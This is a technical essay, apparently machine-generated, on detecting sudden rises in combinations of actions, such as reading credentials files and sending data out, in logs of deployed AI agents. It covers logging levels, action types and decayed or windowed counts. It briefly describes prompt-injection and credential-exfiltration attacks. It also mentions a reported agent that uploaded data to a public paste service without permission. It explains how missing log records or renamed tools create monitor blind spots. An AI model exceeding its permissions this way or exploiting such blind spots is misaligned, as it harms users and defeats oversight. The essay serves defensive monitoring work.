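# Detecting sudden shifts in the combinations of actions that deployed AI agents take

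## Agent logs, combinations of actions and sudden shifts

An AI agent is a program in which a language model works on a task by calling a tool, reading the result and choosing the next call, until it finishes or gives up. Companies run many such agents to write code or answer customers, and each run leaves a log of the agent's steps. Detecting sudden shifts in combinations of actions means monitoring these logs as they accumulate and raising an alarm when two or more kinds of step start to appear together in the same runs much more often than before. Each step may be ordinary on its own. For example, agents open files containing passwords and send data over the network, often for good reasons, but a jump in the number of runs that do both is still worth checking.

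Most research on logs looks for individual sessions or time windows that are abnormal, rather than for changes in how common a combination of actions is. *LLM4Log* (2026), a review of log analysis with language models, describes the usual method, which is to split the log into sessions or time windows, convert each one into some representation, and score how abnormal it looks. Work on agents follows the same pattern. *Log Analysis for LLM-Based Agents* (Wang, Sun and colleagues, 2026) surveys 90 studies published between 2024 and August 2026. Nine of these detect anomalies in how agents carry out tasks, and all nine assess a single run or part of one. Detecting whether a combination has become more common across a fleet requires counting over many runs.

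### What an agent log records

The most accessible log comes from the agent program itself. Claude Code and Codex, the coding agents of Anthropic and OpenAI, keep one for every session by default. In *TraceLab*, Zhu, Jacob and colleagues (2026) collected 4,265 of these sessions from 43 developers and found that the two programs' logs differ in format but have the same contents: the model and its permission settings, the user's messages, the model's reasoning in encrypted form, its visible output, the tool calls with their arguments, and the results. Every event has a time stamp. The tool calls matter most for counting because each names an action the agent took, such as "Read" with a file path or "Bash" with a shell command.

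Wang and colleagues sort logging systems by where the recording happens. Some keep one record per call to a model or a tool, some tie all the steps of a run together, and some capture the messages that pass between agents or between an agent and an outside service. The surveyed systems record what happens inside one agent well, but their records of hand-offs between agents are patchy. These gaps can hide a combination of actions. If one agent reads a password file and passes the contents to a second agent, which sends them out, each agent's log records only half of the combination.

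System calls are a level below tool calls. They are the requests that any program makes to the operating system when it opens a file, starts another program or sends data. As Bühler, Biagiola and colleagues (2026) explain in *AgentSpy*, an agent's own log can miss what a helper script does. If the script reads the user's private keys and uploads them, the log shows one command, with no trace of the files or the server that received them. Recording system calls from outside the agent captures both. But a system call alone gives little hint of what the agent was trying to do, so *AgentSight* (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, 2025) pairs system calls with the traffic between the agent and its model.

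System-level logs are also bulky and noisy. King, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *On the Effectiveness of Kernel-Level Evidence for Agent Security*, recorded 4,047 agent sessions with about 3,500 system-level events each, while the median session in the TraceLab collection has 25 tool calls. The difference is more than a hundredfold, although the workloads are not the same. *AgentLoupe* (2026), which presents another recorder of this type, points out that the same request expands into a different set of system actions on each run.

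How much the level of logging matters depends on the behaviour. King and colleagues planted attacks in tools, files, web pages and user prompts, and gave ten detectors the application-level evidence, the system calls, or both. They scored the detectors by AUROC, the probability that a detector ranks a randomly chosen malicious session above a randomly chosen benign one, where 0.5 is equivalent to guessing. For an attack that quietly copies credentials into a log file, the average was 0.586 on application-level evidence and 0.976 on system calls, because neither the reading nor the copying appears in the agent's transcript. For an attack that manipulates retrieved text, the average was 0.906 on application-level evidence and 0.703 on system calls. The detectors had seen examples of the same attacks in training, so these scores are better evidence of where each attack is visible than of how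 accurate the detectors would be in the field.

This problem is starker for a monitor that counts combinations. If the log omits one half of a combination, the count for that combination stays at zero whatever the agents do, and no later analysis can recover the missing half.

### From log lines to countable sessions

Here is a short invented log, in which three runs overlap in time.

| Time | Session | Logged step | Action type |
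|---|---|---|---|
| 09:00:01 | A | opens src/app.py | read file |
| 09:00:02 | B | opens ~/.aws/credentials | read credentials file |
| 09:00:04 | A | runs the test suite | run tests |
| 09:00:05 | B | uploads 2 KB to an outside server | send data to outside host |
| 09:00:07 | A | saves src/app.py | write file |
| 09:00:08 | C | opens notes.md | read file |
| 09:00:09 | A | runs the test suite | run tests |
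| 09:00:11 | C | uploads 40 KB to an outside server | send data to outside host |
| 09:00:14 | C | uploads the same 40 KB after an error | send data to outside host |

An *action* is one logged step reduced to a type, as in the last column: the particular path or server drops out and the kind of step remains. A *session* is one run of an agent on one task. Sorting the nine lines by session and throwing away repeats leaves three sets:

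- A: read file, run tests, write file
- B: read credentials file, send data to outside host
- C: read file, send data to outside host

A *combination* is a set of action types that occur in the same session, and its *rate* is the share of sessions that contain it. Write S₁, …, Sₙ for the sets of action types in n sessions, and X for a combination. Then

rate(X) = (number of sessions i with X ⊆ Sᵢ) / n.

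The pair "read credentials file, send data to outside host" occurs in one of the three sessions, so its rate is 1/3. The single action "send data to outside host" has a rate of 2/3. It appears on three log lines, but two of them are in session C, which counts only once.

Studies define a session differently. King and colleagues start each task in a fresh container, an isolated environment on the machine, and the session lasts as long as the container. In the TraceLab data, a session lasts as long as the agent keeps its accumulated context, and the user may make many separate requests in that time. The median session has one request, the mean is 9.2, and one session in a hundred has 137 or more. Treating each of those long sessions as one set would mix actions from dozens of tasks and produce pairs of unrelated actions. For such data, a single request is closer than a session to "one run on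 one task".

The *baseline* of a combination is the rate to expect if the agent's behaviour has not changed. The simplest estimate is last month's average, but it is often poor because agents do different work at weekends, customers come and go, and developers add tools. Such behaviour is *nonstationary*, meaning that its normal rates change over time, so the baseline has to change too.

### What makes a shift sudden

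Suppose a fleet of agents handles 10,000 sessions a day. For two months, an agent reads a credentials file and sends data to an outside host in about 2 sessions a day. Then the number rises to 8 a day and stays there. The rate has quadrupled from 0.02% to 0.08%, but 9,992 of the 10,000 daily sessions still do not contain this combination of actions.

The cause of a sudden shift could be a new customer whose deployments need a cloud key, an instruction someone hid in a popular web page, or a shortcut the agents found. Bühler and colleagues mention an example of such a shortcut, which OpenAI disclosed in September 2026. An agent already had the correct data on its own machine, but uploaded it to a public paste service without permission, so that its browser tool would have a link to cite. A single session like this is a curiosity, but if the workaround spreads through a fleet, the number of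 sessions that read local data and upload it rises.

Inspecting sessions one at a time may not reveal the change. In King and colleagues' corpus, the median benign session matches the median malicious one on the system-call features that best separate the two classes. The two classes differ on these features in the most extreme tenth of sessions.

A *sudden shift* is a rise in a combination's rate over a time that is short compared with the period used to learn the baseline. The invented counts below show how it differs from several similar patterns.

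| Pattern | Case | Sessions per day with the combination |
|---|---|---|
| Sudden shift | reads a credentials file and sends data to an outside host | 2, 1, 3, 2, 8, 9, 7, 8 on eight successive days |
| Outlier | lists a directory and deletes files; on day five, one session deletes 4,000 of them | 30, 29, 31, 30, 31, 30, 29, 30 |
| Novelty | changes a firewall rule and creates a user account, for the first time ever | 0, 0, 0, 0, 1, 0, 0, 0 |
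| Slow drift | the credentials case again, over eight months | 2, 3, 3, 4, 5, 6, 7, 8 as monthly averages |
| Merely frequent | reads a file and edits a file | 6,010, 5,970, 6,040, 5,990, 6,000, 6,020, 5,980, 6,010 |

The mass deletion happens within a single session and doesn't change the daily count, so only a check on individual sessions will find it. The firewall case has no past rate to compare with, so it will take a few more days of logs to tell whether it is a one-off or the start of a surge. The drifting combination reaches the same 8 a day as the sudden one, but it changes so little each month that a baseline updated from recent behaviour will adjust to it without raising an alarm. The combination in the last row is frequent every day, so its high count alone is not a sign of a shift.

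Whether a rise counts as sudden depends on the baseline. A rise that takes a week is sudden against a baseline learned over six months but gradual against one learned over ten days. Suddenness also doesn't measure harm. If the 8 sessions are leaking passwords, they leak the same number whether the rise to 8 was slow or sudden.

### Coarse and fine action types

The choice of action types determines which shifts a monitor can find. Tool names are a bad choice for coding agents. Zhu and colleagues found more than 80 distinct tools in their sessions, but over 80% of all calls went to just three, which were Bash, Read and Edit in Claude Code and their counterparts in Codex. A single shell command can read a credentials file and post it to an outside server. If the monitor keeps only tool names, that session contains "Bash", just like thousands of harmless ones. To catch it, the program that assigns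 types must look at the call's arguments, where the path identifies the credentials file and the address identifies the outside server. Types can also be too specific. If every file path had its own type, hardly any combination would occur twice.

Published studies of agent traces tend to sort actions into coarse categories. *Your Agent Has a Genome* (Deng, 2026) probably uses the coarsest scheme, which reduces every step to one of four letters, for explore, execute, plan and verify. Deng, an independent researcher, applied it to 347 runs of one production system and looked for three-letter sequences associated with failure. Only the sequence plan, explore, plan had a statistically significant effect. The 42 tasks that contained it succeeded 83.3% of the time, against 92.5% overall. The finding is tentative because it rests on one system, one model and 26 failed tasks. The scheme is useless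 for the credentials case because reading the file becomes "explore" and sending the data becomes "execute", and those two letters make up 84% of all steps in Deng's data.

Bouzenia and Pradel (2025), in *Understanding Software Engineering Agents*, took a middle course with eight categories, including "search", "generate fix" and "run tests". They studied 2,822 steps from 120 runs of three bug-fixing agents. They categorized known tools automatically and sorted the rest by hand, discussing the doubtful cases. They set aside the 8.3% of actions that fitted no category. Labelling by hand isn't feasible for a fleet with 10,000 sessions a day, and setting actions aside is risky for a safety monitor because unfamiliar actions are likely to be among them. Assigning these actions to a type called "other" would at least allow the monitor to count them.

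Cho, Cardenoso Fernandez and colleagues (2026) assign action types without hand labels in *Automata from Agent Traces*. If a message contains a tool call, their program uses the function name. Otherwise it uses an action tag or the command name, or, if there is neither, the sender's role and the type of content. Across twelve public datasets, this gives between 6 and 42 action types. They also predicted which runs would fail, using both these types and a coarser version based only on the sender's role. The results differed by 0.05 AUROC or more only on datasets where the coarser version left three types or fewer. This is reassuring for predicting failure, which shows signs throughout a run, but it does not carry over to the credentials case, which depends on two particular steps.

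A sensible scheme for safety therefore uses broad types for most actions and narrow types for those that could do damage, such as reading credentials files, contacting outside hosts or changing permissions. Whoever runs the monitor should also keep the raw log, so that they can count past occurrences of a type that is defined only after an incident.

### Sets, sequences and spans

Treating a run as a set of actions discards their order, but often loses little useful information. Bühler and colleagues summarise each run by counting the commands it executed, the files it touched and the hosts it contacted, without recording their order. They ran 77 tasks three times each with three models. In 92.2% of comparisons, repeated runs of the same task resembled each other more than runs in a group that included another task.

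Order does carry information, though. Cho and colleagues found that knowing an agent's previous action removes 51 to 68% of the uncertainty (entropy) about the next one. For some combinations, order is essential. An agent that reads a credentials file and then sends data may be leaking the credentials, which it could not have done before reading them. One of King and colleagues' signatures for a successful attack is that the process opens a credentials file and then sends data to the attacker's address.

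Bouzenia and Pradel count sequences of four consecutive steps, because four gave a richer set of recurring patterns than five or six. In failed runs of one agent, RepairAgent, the prominent sequences were repeated "generate fix" steps, while successful runs mixed fixing with exploring and explaining. Counting consecutive steps suits patterns like these, but a leak detector has to allow gaps. If an agent read a credentials file, ran ten tests and then uploaded something, no four-step sequence would contain both the read and the upload.

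The order of actions in a log can also be arbitrary. In *IdeaTrail* (2026), a collection of agent runs on developing research ideas, the average message from the model contained 3.27 tool calls, all issued before any result came back, so their order in the log means little. Sets are therefore the safer default, with ordered sequences for the few combinations where order matters.

Very long sessions also contain many pairs of actions by chance, and one TraceLab session in a hundred has at least 1,438 tool calls. Splitting these sessions into spans of, say, 50 steps and counting a pair only when both actions fall in the same span removes most of the chance pairs. But it also misses a leak in which the agent reads a file in the morning and sends it in the afternoon.

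Each session should count only once, whatever the span. Suppose one agent gets stuck in a loop and reads the credentials file and posts to an outside server 60 times. Counting every occurrence raises the daily total from 2 to 62, which looks like a fleet-wide event, while counting sessions raises it from 2 to 3. Such loops are common enough to matter, and they are more frequent in failed runs. In Bouzenia and Pradel's data, RepairAgent repeated its previous action unchanged in 11.3% of consecutive pairs in failed runs, against 5.3% in successful ones. A count of occurrences would therefore rise whenever the tasks got harder. Counting by session does treat an agent that uploads 500 files the same as one that uploads a single file, but a limit on individual sessions can catch the large upload.

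### How many combinations there are

*TRACER* (Kher, DK and colleagues, 2026) tested how well models select tools in an environment that offered 128 of them, so 100 action types is a modest assumption for a varied fleet. A set of m types contains m(m−1)/2 pairs and m(m−1)(m−2)/6 triples. With 100 types, there are 4,950 pairs, 161,700 triples and 3,921,225 sets of four. If order matters, the number of pairs doubles to 9,900 and the number of triples grows sixfold to 970,200.

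When a busy session with 30 distinct action types ends, the monitor adds one to the count for each of the session's 435 pairs and 4,060 triples. Ten thousand such sessions a day would require over 40 million updates for the triples alone, so practical monitors need methods for counting many combinations in limited memory.

A combination is never more frequent than any of its parts, because a session that contains the whole combination also contains each part. In symbols, if X ⊆ Y, then rate(Y) ≤ rate(X). If only 3 sessions today read a credentials file, no pair or triple that includes this action can have a count above 3, so a program looking for combinations that appear in at least ten sessions can skip all of them without counting them. This rule depends on counting sessions rather than occurrences. If the looping agent had read the file once and posted 60 times, counting occurrences would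 give 60 read-and-send pairs from one read.

The rule limits the level of a count, not how fast it grows. Suppose that on a normal day 40 sessions read a credentials file, 500 send data to an outside host, and 2 do both. After the shift, 8 do both. The totals can still be 40 and 500 if 32 sessions now only read the file, down from 38, and 492 only send data, down from 498. A monitor that saved effort by checking only combinations whose parts are rising would miss this fourfold increase.

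### Missing records and renamed tools

A count can also jump because the log has changed while the agents have not. If a logger loses 30% of all records at random, a session that performs each of two actions once will show both with a probability of 0.7 × 0.7 = 0.49. For three actions, the probability is about 0.34. Missing records therefore lower the counts of combinations more than the counts of single actions. When engineers repair the logger, the counts of single actions rise by about 43%, those of pairs roughly double, and those of triples nearly triple.

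Losing the session label causes a different problem, because nothing else ties together the records of an agent's conversation. Honeycomb, a vendor of monitoring software, therefore requires a conversation identifier on every such record. Without it, the credentials read and the upload may be assigned to different sessions, and the pair is missed. If two sessions share a label by mistake, the log shows pairs that no agent performed. King and colleagues tested for such mixing in 30 sessions, run three at a time, and found none of the 8,240 events in the wrong session's log.

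Identifiers for single calls can also mislead. In *IdeaTrail*, a tool call's identifier is unique only within one batch of calls, and 723 runs use the same identifier more than once. Software that assumes identifiers are unique throughout a run will attach results to the wrong calls without warning. A monitor that uses results to define action types, such as "upload succeeded" and "upload refused", would then count events that did not happen.

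Renaming is the most ordinary of these disturbances. With 100 action types, each type belongs to 99 pairs and 4,851 triples. If a developer renames a tool and nobody updates the mapping, the count for every combination in use that includes the old name drops to zero, and the same combinations under the new name start from zero. A program that looks for sudden rises then raises a burst of alarms about the new combinations. If only half of the fleet has the update, each name gets about half of the true count. Detectors trained on the old tools can also perform worse, for related reasons.

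Standards for these logs are also changing, which limits how much they help. OpenTelemetry's *Semantic conventions for generative AI systems* define common field names, but the project has not yet declared them stable. Older logging software keeps writing the old names by default, so one fleet's log can mix versions. Greptime (2026), a database company, lists the changes in each release. Version 1.37 replaced the field that names the model's provider, and version 1.41 made the tool's name a required part of the title of each tool record. A monitor that reads action types from those titles would register the version 1.41 change as a shift in every tool at once.

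The remedy is a table that maps each raw name, in each version, to an action type, and that someone updates before a new tool goes live. Even then, Wang and colleagues caution that records with the same structure may not mean the same thing. "Send message" may be an e-mail to a customer in one framework and a note to another agent in another. If both map to one action type, moving work between the frameworks changes what the count measures. Some of the surveyed systems use a language model for the mapping, which handles unfamiliar formats better. But different labelling methods can divide the same record at different points, so a change in the labelling model could look like a change in the agents. Fixed rules, like those of Cho and colleagues, avoid this problem because they always give the same log line the same type.

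## Measuring recent frequency with windows and decay

The rate of a combination is always measured over some stretch of the log. For the credentials pair in the fleet with 10,000 sessions a day, it is 0.02% before the shift and 0.08% after it, but someone watching the log as it grows doesn't know where the shift occurs. Averaging over too much history dilutes the new sessions with old ones, while averaging over too little makes an ordinary busy afternoon look like a shift. The methods for measuring recent frequency differ mainly in how they discard old sessions.

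### Counting since the start, or over a sliding window

The simplest monitor counts the sessions containing each combination since logging began, along with the total number of sessions. Researchers on data streams call this the *landmark model*, the landmark being the moment when counting starts. Because the counts include every past session, they are slow to reflect a change. After two months, the fleet has logged 600,000 sessions, 120 of them with the credentials pair. A day after the shift, the totals are 610,000 and 128, so the overall rate has moved from 0.020% to 0.021%. After a fourfold rise like this one, the overall rate takes half the length of the history to double, which is 30 days here and would be a year with two years of history.

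Giannella, Han and colleagues object to the landmark model on similar grounds in *Mining Frequent Patterns in Data Streams at Multiple Time Granularities*. A shop with several years of records learns little about its current business from a total that counts old and new purchases equally.

A *sliding window* counts only the most recent w sessions. With w = 100,000, or ten days of traffic, the count for the credentials pair is normally about 20. Each day after the shift adds 8 occurrences and removes 2, so the count rises to 26, then 32, and reaches 80 after ten days. Each occurrence counts fully for ten days and then not at all, so the count can fall even if the agents' current behavior hasn't changed. For example, if five of the 20 occurrences fell on the same day, the count loses five when that day leaves the window.

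To subtract old sessions, the monitor has to store a record of them. It can store the position of each combination's occurrences. This takes about 20 numbers for the credentials pair but 60,000 for "reads a file and edits a file", which occurs 6,000 times a day. Daily subtotals take ten numbers per combination, but then the window moves only once a day.

Choosing the window's length is harder than deciding how to store it. *Mining Frequent Itemsets in a Stream* (Calders, Dexters and Goethals, 2007) plots several measures on a simulated stream in which the true frequency of one combination jumps up and down. A window of 200 records showed the jumps, but a window of 400 missed some and made others look much smaller than they were. The best length depends on how long a jump lasts, which nobody knows beforehand, and is unlikely to be the same for thousands of combinations.

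### Fine detail for recent periods, coarse detail for old ones

A *tilted-time window* keeps counts for several periods at once, short ones for the recent past and longer ones further back, which avoids having to choose a single window length. Giannella and colleagues describe a version that follows the calendar, covering the last four quarter-hours, the last 24 hours and the last 31 days. This takes 59 counts per combination, compared with 2,976 for a month of separate quarter-hour counts. Their second version doubles the length of the period at each step back, so a year takes about 17 counts, plus a few spare ones for updating, instead of 35,136.

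Apart from the newest period, each period length has room for two counts, one of them a spare. When a third arrives, the update merges the two older ones into a single count at the next period length, which is twice as long. The table below applies this rule to daily counts of the credentials pair, which are 2, 1, 3, 2, 8, 9, 7, 8 for the first eight days, as before, and 8, 9, 7, 8 for the next four. Brackets mark the spares.

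| End of day | Stored counts, newest first |
|---|---|
| 8 | day 8: 8; day 7: 7; days 5–6: 17; days 1–4: 8 |
| 9 | day 9: 8; day 8: 8; [day 7: 7]; days 5–6: 17; days 1–4: 8 |
| 10 | day 10: 9; day 9: 8; days 7–8: 15; [days 5–6: 17]; days 1–4: 8 |
| 12 | day 12: 8; day 11: 7; days 9–10: 17; days 5–8: 32; [days 1–4: 8] |

After twelve days, five numbers still show a rate of 2 a day for the first four days and about 8 a day since. The table still counts every occurrence but no longer records the exact day of each. Here, a block boundary happens to fall at the start of the shift. If the shift had started on day 3, with counts of 2, 1, 8 and 9, the oldest block would contain 20 and look like four days at 5 a day.

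*Mining Frequent Itemsets Over Arbitrary Time Intervals in Data Streams* (Giannella, Han and colleagues, 2003) describes a program that limits this error. When someone asks about a past interval, the program uses the nearest block boundaries. The user sets how far these may be from the requested dates, as a fraction of how long ago the dates were, and the program keeps enough blocks of each length to stay within that limit. An investigator could therefore date the start of a surge more precisely if it began last week than if it began last winter. The doubling version also mixes weekdays with weekends once its blocks are several days long. For a fleet whose activity follows a weekly pattern, the calendar version is better, at least for the most recent month.

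Giannella and colleagues keep these tables in a data structure called FP-stream, which stores them only for combinations that are common enough. It drops a table's oldest entries once the combination is rare both in those periods and overall since then. In one set of experiments on simulated shopping baskets, a combination had to appear in at least 0.05% of a batch to get a table. The credentials pair, at 0.02% before the shift, would get a table only after rising to 0.08%, so there would be no earlier counts to compare it with. The 0.05% threshold suited their goal of finding combinations above 0.5%, but a safety monitor needs the history of much rarer ones.

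### The decayed score

*Exponential decay* replaces the table with a single number. At the end of each session, the monitor multiplies the old score by 1 − c and adds 1 if the session contained the combination:

new score = (1 − c) × old score + x,

where x is 1 if the combination occurred and 0 if it did not. The decay constant c is the fraction of a past occurrence's weight that is lost with each new session. Lecture slides by Kang, a computer scientist at Seoul National University, give the same rule and suggest values of c such as 10⁻⁶ or 10⁻⁹. These suit much busier streams. At 10,000 sessions a day, c = 10⁻⁹ would take centuries to discard anything.

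The weight of an occurrence j sessions ago has been multiplied j times by 1 − c, so it is now (1 − c)ʲ. The decayed score is the sum of these weights over all past occurrences.

If every session contained the combination, the score would settle at 1 + (1 − c) + (1 − c)² + …, which equals 1/c. With c = 1/50,000, the score therefore covers the equivalent of 50,000 sessions, or five days of traffic. Because the weights decline gradually, the latest 50,000 sessions hold about 63% of the total weight, and older ones hold the other 37%.

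The *half-life* h is the number of sessions after which an occurrence has lost half its weight, so (1 − c)ʰ = 1/2. For small c, ln(1 − c) ≈ −c, which gives h ≈ 0.693/c. In the example, h is 34,657 sessions, or about three and a half days.

If the combination has a constant rate p, each past session contributes p times its weight on average, so the score averages p/c. For the credentials pair, this is 0.0002 × 50,000 = 10.

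If sessions are independent, the variance of the score is the sum of the variances of their contributions. A session contributes either its full weight or nothing, so the variance of its contribution is p(1 − p) times the weight squared. The squared weights form another geometric series, which sums to 1/(1 − (1 − c)²) = 1/(c(2 − c)). The variance of the score is therefore p(1 − p)/(c(2 − c)), or about p/(2c) when p and c are both small. In the example, the variance is 5 and the standard deviation is about 2.2.

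Montana State University's *Exponentially Weighted Moving Average Control Charts*, a set of course notes on monitoring factory output, derives the same variance for a moving average equal to c times the decayed score. The formula assumes that occurrences are independent, which is doubtful for agents. If one customer's script starts twenty similar sessions at once, occurrences arrive in clumps and the score varies more than the formula predicts.

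The derivation in the notes also has a start-up term, because a score that starts at zero takes time to accumulate. The credentials pair averages 1.8 after one day and 6.3 after five, as it climbs towards 10. In a new monitor, every combination in the log would show a similar climb, which a careless reader could mistake for a fleet-wide surge. Montana State recommends starting from a known target value or the average of some preliminary data. For the decayed score, this means starting at p/c, with p estimated from old logs.

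Successive scores are also strongly correlated, because they share most of their history. The correlation between scores n sessions apart is (1 − c)ⁿ, which is 0.82 for scores one day apart in the example. A score that is high on Monday will probably stay high on Tuesday and Wednesday even if nothing more happens, so three high days in a row are not three separate pieces of evidence.

The monitor can store the time of the last update beside each score and apply the accumulated decay only when the item next appears, instead of multiplying every score after every session. *Mining frequent items in the time fading model* (Cafaro, Pulimeno and colleagues, 2016) describes an earlier algorithm that does this. The credentials pair appears about once in 5,000 sessions. Over such a gap, a score of 10 shrinks to 9.05, and the new occurrence raises it to 10.05. The score stays near 10 because the loss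 between occurrences roughly balances the gain from each one.

### Speed against noise

When the credentials pair rises to 8 sessions a day, its expected score starts moving towards 0.0008 × 50,000 = 40. After n further sessions it is

40 − 30 × (1 − c)ⁿ.

This gives about 15.4 after one day, 19.9 after two and 32.6 after a week. The rise is 2.4 times the normal standard deviation after one day and 4.4 times after two, so the change is hard to tell from chance on the first evening but fairly clear on the second.

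A shorter memory reacts sooner. With c = 1/10,000, the memory is equivalent to one day, and the normal score is 2 with a standard deviation of 1. The expected score rises to 5.8 one day after the shift and 7.2 after two days, and eventually approaches 8. But the standard deviation is now half the normal score, compared with 22% for the longer memory.

The table shows each measure in sessions per day, so each should be 2.0 before the shift and 8.0 long after it.

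| Measure | Normal standard deviation | After 1 day | After 2 days | After 7 days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Count since the start, 60 days earlier | 0.18 | 2.1 | 2.2 | 2.6 |
| Sliding window of 100,000 sessions | 0.45 | 2.6 | 3.2 | 6.2 |
| Decay with c = 1/50,000 | 0.45 | 3.1 | 4.0 | 6.5 |
| Decay with c = 1/10,000 | 1.00 | 5.8 | 7.2 | 8.0 |

The second and third rows have the same noise because their settings follow a rule in SAS's *EWMACHART Statement*, a manual page for statistical software. A window of w observations and a decayed average with constant c have equal variance when c = 2/(w + 1). A decay constant of 1/50,000 therefore matches a ten-day window, not a five-day one. At equal noise, the decayed average reflects more of this shift than the window does for about the first eight days, because it gives new sessions more weight than old ones. The window then overtakes it and reflects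 only the new rate after ten days, while the decayed average still includes some of the old rate. Decay is better for catching a shift early, and it needs less storage.

Whether the short memory works better than the long one depends on the size of the shift. In the rise to 8 sessions a day, the short memory is more standard deviations above normal for the first two and a half days. After that the long memory is higher, and it ends up 13.4 standard deviations above normal, compared with 6 for the short one. If the pair had only doubled, to 4 sessions a day, the short memory would never average more than 2 standard deviations above normal, while the long one would reach 4.5.

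Measuring changes in standard deviations also makes the short memory look better than it is, because its scores change in large steps. A combination that averages 2 sessions a day will occur in five or more on about one day in nineteen by chance. Each occurrence adds 1 to the score, which is a whole standard deviation when c = 1/10,000, so three in one afternoon can take the score from 2 to nearly 5 even though the agents' behaviour has not changed. Since a decayed score is only one number, a monitor can keep both a fast-decaying and a slow-decaying score for each combination.

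### Decay per session or per hour

So far the score has decayed with each session. It could instead decay with each hour, which makes no difference if traffic is steady at 10,000 sessions a day. Losing 1/120 of the score each hour also gives a five-day memory and a normal score of 10.

Decay per hour and decay per session give different scores when traffic changes. Suppose a large customer joins and traffic doubles to 20,000 sessions a day, while the credentials pair still occurs in 0.02% of sessions, or 4 times a day. With decay per hour, the pair's score climbs from 10 to 20, and every other combination's score rises in proportion. With decay per session, the score stays at 10 because occurrences arrive twice as fast but also fade twice as fast. If traffic instead falls to 2,000 sessions a day over a weekend, an hourly score of 10 drops to about 7.4 by Sunday night, and its recovery the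 following week looks like a rise in the pair's rate.

Decay per session therefore measures the rate, which is what a shift in behaviour changes. The drawback is that old sessions take more days to lose their weight when traffic is low. Fifty thousand sessions take five days at normal traffic and 25 days at 2,000 a day, so a brief surge just before a long holiday would still strongly affect the score afterwards.

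An operator who needs a memory of fixed length in days can let both the number of occurrences and the total number of sessions decay per hour, then divide the first by the second. When traffic doubles, both totals rise together and the ratio stays at 0.02%. This requires storing only one extra number for the whole fleet, the decayed session total. The undivided hourly score is still useful because the number of password leaks per day matters to the people affected, whatever share of sessions those leaks represent.

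Decay by the clock raises a practical problem. The weight of an occurrence depends on its age, and the age of everything in memory changes all the time. Cormode, Shkapenyuk and colleagues (2009), in *Forward decay*, argue that the usual definition is backwards for this reason. They measure forward from a fixed landmark instead. If the landmark is L and an occurrence has the time stamp tᵢ, its weight at time t is

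g(tᵢ − L) / g(t − L),

where g is a function that never decreases. The numerator depends only on when the occurrence happened, so the monitor can compute it once and add it to a running sum. The denominator is the same for every occurrence, and the monitor divides by it only when someone needs the score.

For example, g(n) = e^(0.2n), with n in days, reproduces the five-day memory. An occurrence on day 5 adds e¹ ≈ 2.7 to the sum, and one on day 10 adds e² ≈ 7.4. On day 10 the monitor divides by e², giving the two occurrences weights of 0.37 and 1. On day 15 it divides by e³, and the weights become 0.14 and 0.37. These are the same weights that ordinary exponential decay assigns, but the stored numbers do not change between day 10 and day 15.

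As Cafaro and colleagues point out, forward decay also easily handles records that arrive out of order. If a machine was offline and delivers its day-5 log on day 12, each occurrence in it adds the same 2.7 it would have added if the log had arrived on time. The stored sums keep growing, however, and with a one-day memory they would exceed what an ordinary floating-point number can hold in just under two years. Before then, someone has to move the landmark and divide every sum by the same factor. Cormode and colleagues tested forward decay in a production system for data streams and found little or no overhead compared with counting without decay.

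A constant g gives every occurrence a weight of 1, which is the same as counting all occurrences since the start. Cafaro and colleagues prefer g(n) = n², under which an occurrence halfway between the landmark and the present always has a weight of 1/4. This is poorly suited to detecting sudden shifts because the monitor's memory lengthens as it runs. The weights add up to the equivalent of 20 days of traffic after 60 days and about 122 days after a year, so the same shift would take longer to show up the longer the monitor has been running.

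### The highest frequency in any window ending now

All of these methods need someone to choose a memory length in advance, and most apply the same one to every combination. Calders and colleagues propose letting the length vary. For each combination, they consider all windows that end at the present and contain at least a minimum number of records, and take the highest frequency found in any of them. They call this the *max-frequency*. If m is the minimum length and n is the number of sessions so far, then

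max-frequency(X) = the maximum, over k from m to n, of (number of the last k sessions that contain X) / k.

One of their small streams is a b a a a b, with a minimum window length of 3. Let "a" stand for a session with the combination and "b" for one without it. The combination's frequency is 2/3 in the last three sessions (a a b), 3/4 in the last four (a a a b), 3/5 in the last five, and 4/6 in all six. The max-frequency is therefore 3/4, from the window of four.

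Checking every window in a long log would be far too slow, but most starting points are never needed to find the highest frequency. The monitor can permanently delete a starting point if some block of sessions just before it has at least as high a frequency as some block just after it. Starting the window either earlier, to include the block before, or later, to leave out the block after, will then always give a frequency at least as high. Calders and colleagues call the remaining starting points *borders*. For each border, the monitor stores its position and the number of occurrences up to the next one.

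In their example stream, *b a a a b a a*, the borders are at positions 2 and 6. The frequency of *a* is 3/4 in the block from 2 to 5 and 2/2 in the block from 6 onwards. If the next session is *b*, the frequency in the second block falls to 2/3, which is lower than 3/4, so the border at position 6 is removed and its two occurrences are added to those of position 2. The frequencies of the stored blocks therefore always increase from the oldest to the newest, and when there is no minimum length, the newest border gives the answer without a search.

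The list of borders usually stays short. In a month of visits to the University of Antwerp's website, with one record per minute, no page's list had more than about two dozen borders. In the worst case, the list grows with the two-thirds power of the log's length, which would mean about 6,300 borders for two months of the example fleet. That would require a very contrived pattern of occurrences.

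Without a minimum window length, the measure would be useless, because it would reach 100% whenever the combination occurred, in the window containing only that session. A minimum of m sessions prevents this but complicates the deletion rule, because a later starting point can't beat an earlier one if its window is too short to count. In the stream a a a b a a b, the rule would normally delete position 5. But if two more a's follow and m is 3, the window from position 5 is a a b a a, and its frequency of 4/5 is the highest of any window long enough to count. The monitor therefore delays deletions. It works out the borders for the log without its last m sessions, then compares the windows that start at those borders with the window of exactly the last m sessions.

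This method can detect shifts quickly without a fixed window. With a minimum window of 10,000 sessions, the credentials pair reaches an average of at least 8 a day one day after the shift, when the decayed score with c = 1/50,000 is equivalent to only 3.1 a day. At the same time, a slower rise in another combination could show up in a three-week window.

Max-frequency is biased upwards because it takes the maximum over hundreds of thousands of windows, and at least one of them usually has an unusually high frequency by chance. Even with only two windows, the last day and the whole history, the expected max-frequency of the credentials pair before the shift is about 2.5 a day, 27% above the true rate. A shorter minimum window length makes the bias much worse. If the minimum is 1,000 sessions, a single occurrence in the last 1,000 gives a max-frequency of at least 0.1%, five times the true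 rate, and this happens about 18% of the time. A max-frequency should therefore be compared only with max-frequencies from normal periods, not with an ordinary average.

Calders and colleagues argue that their measure is less sensitive to its setting than the others because, in a stream of 10,000 records, minimum window lengths of 10 and 1,000 treat 9,010 of the 10,000 windows the same way. This is true, but the two settings differ on short windows, where chance produces the highest frequencies.

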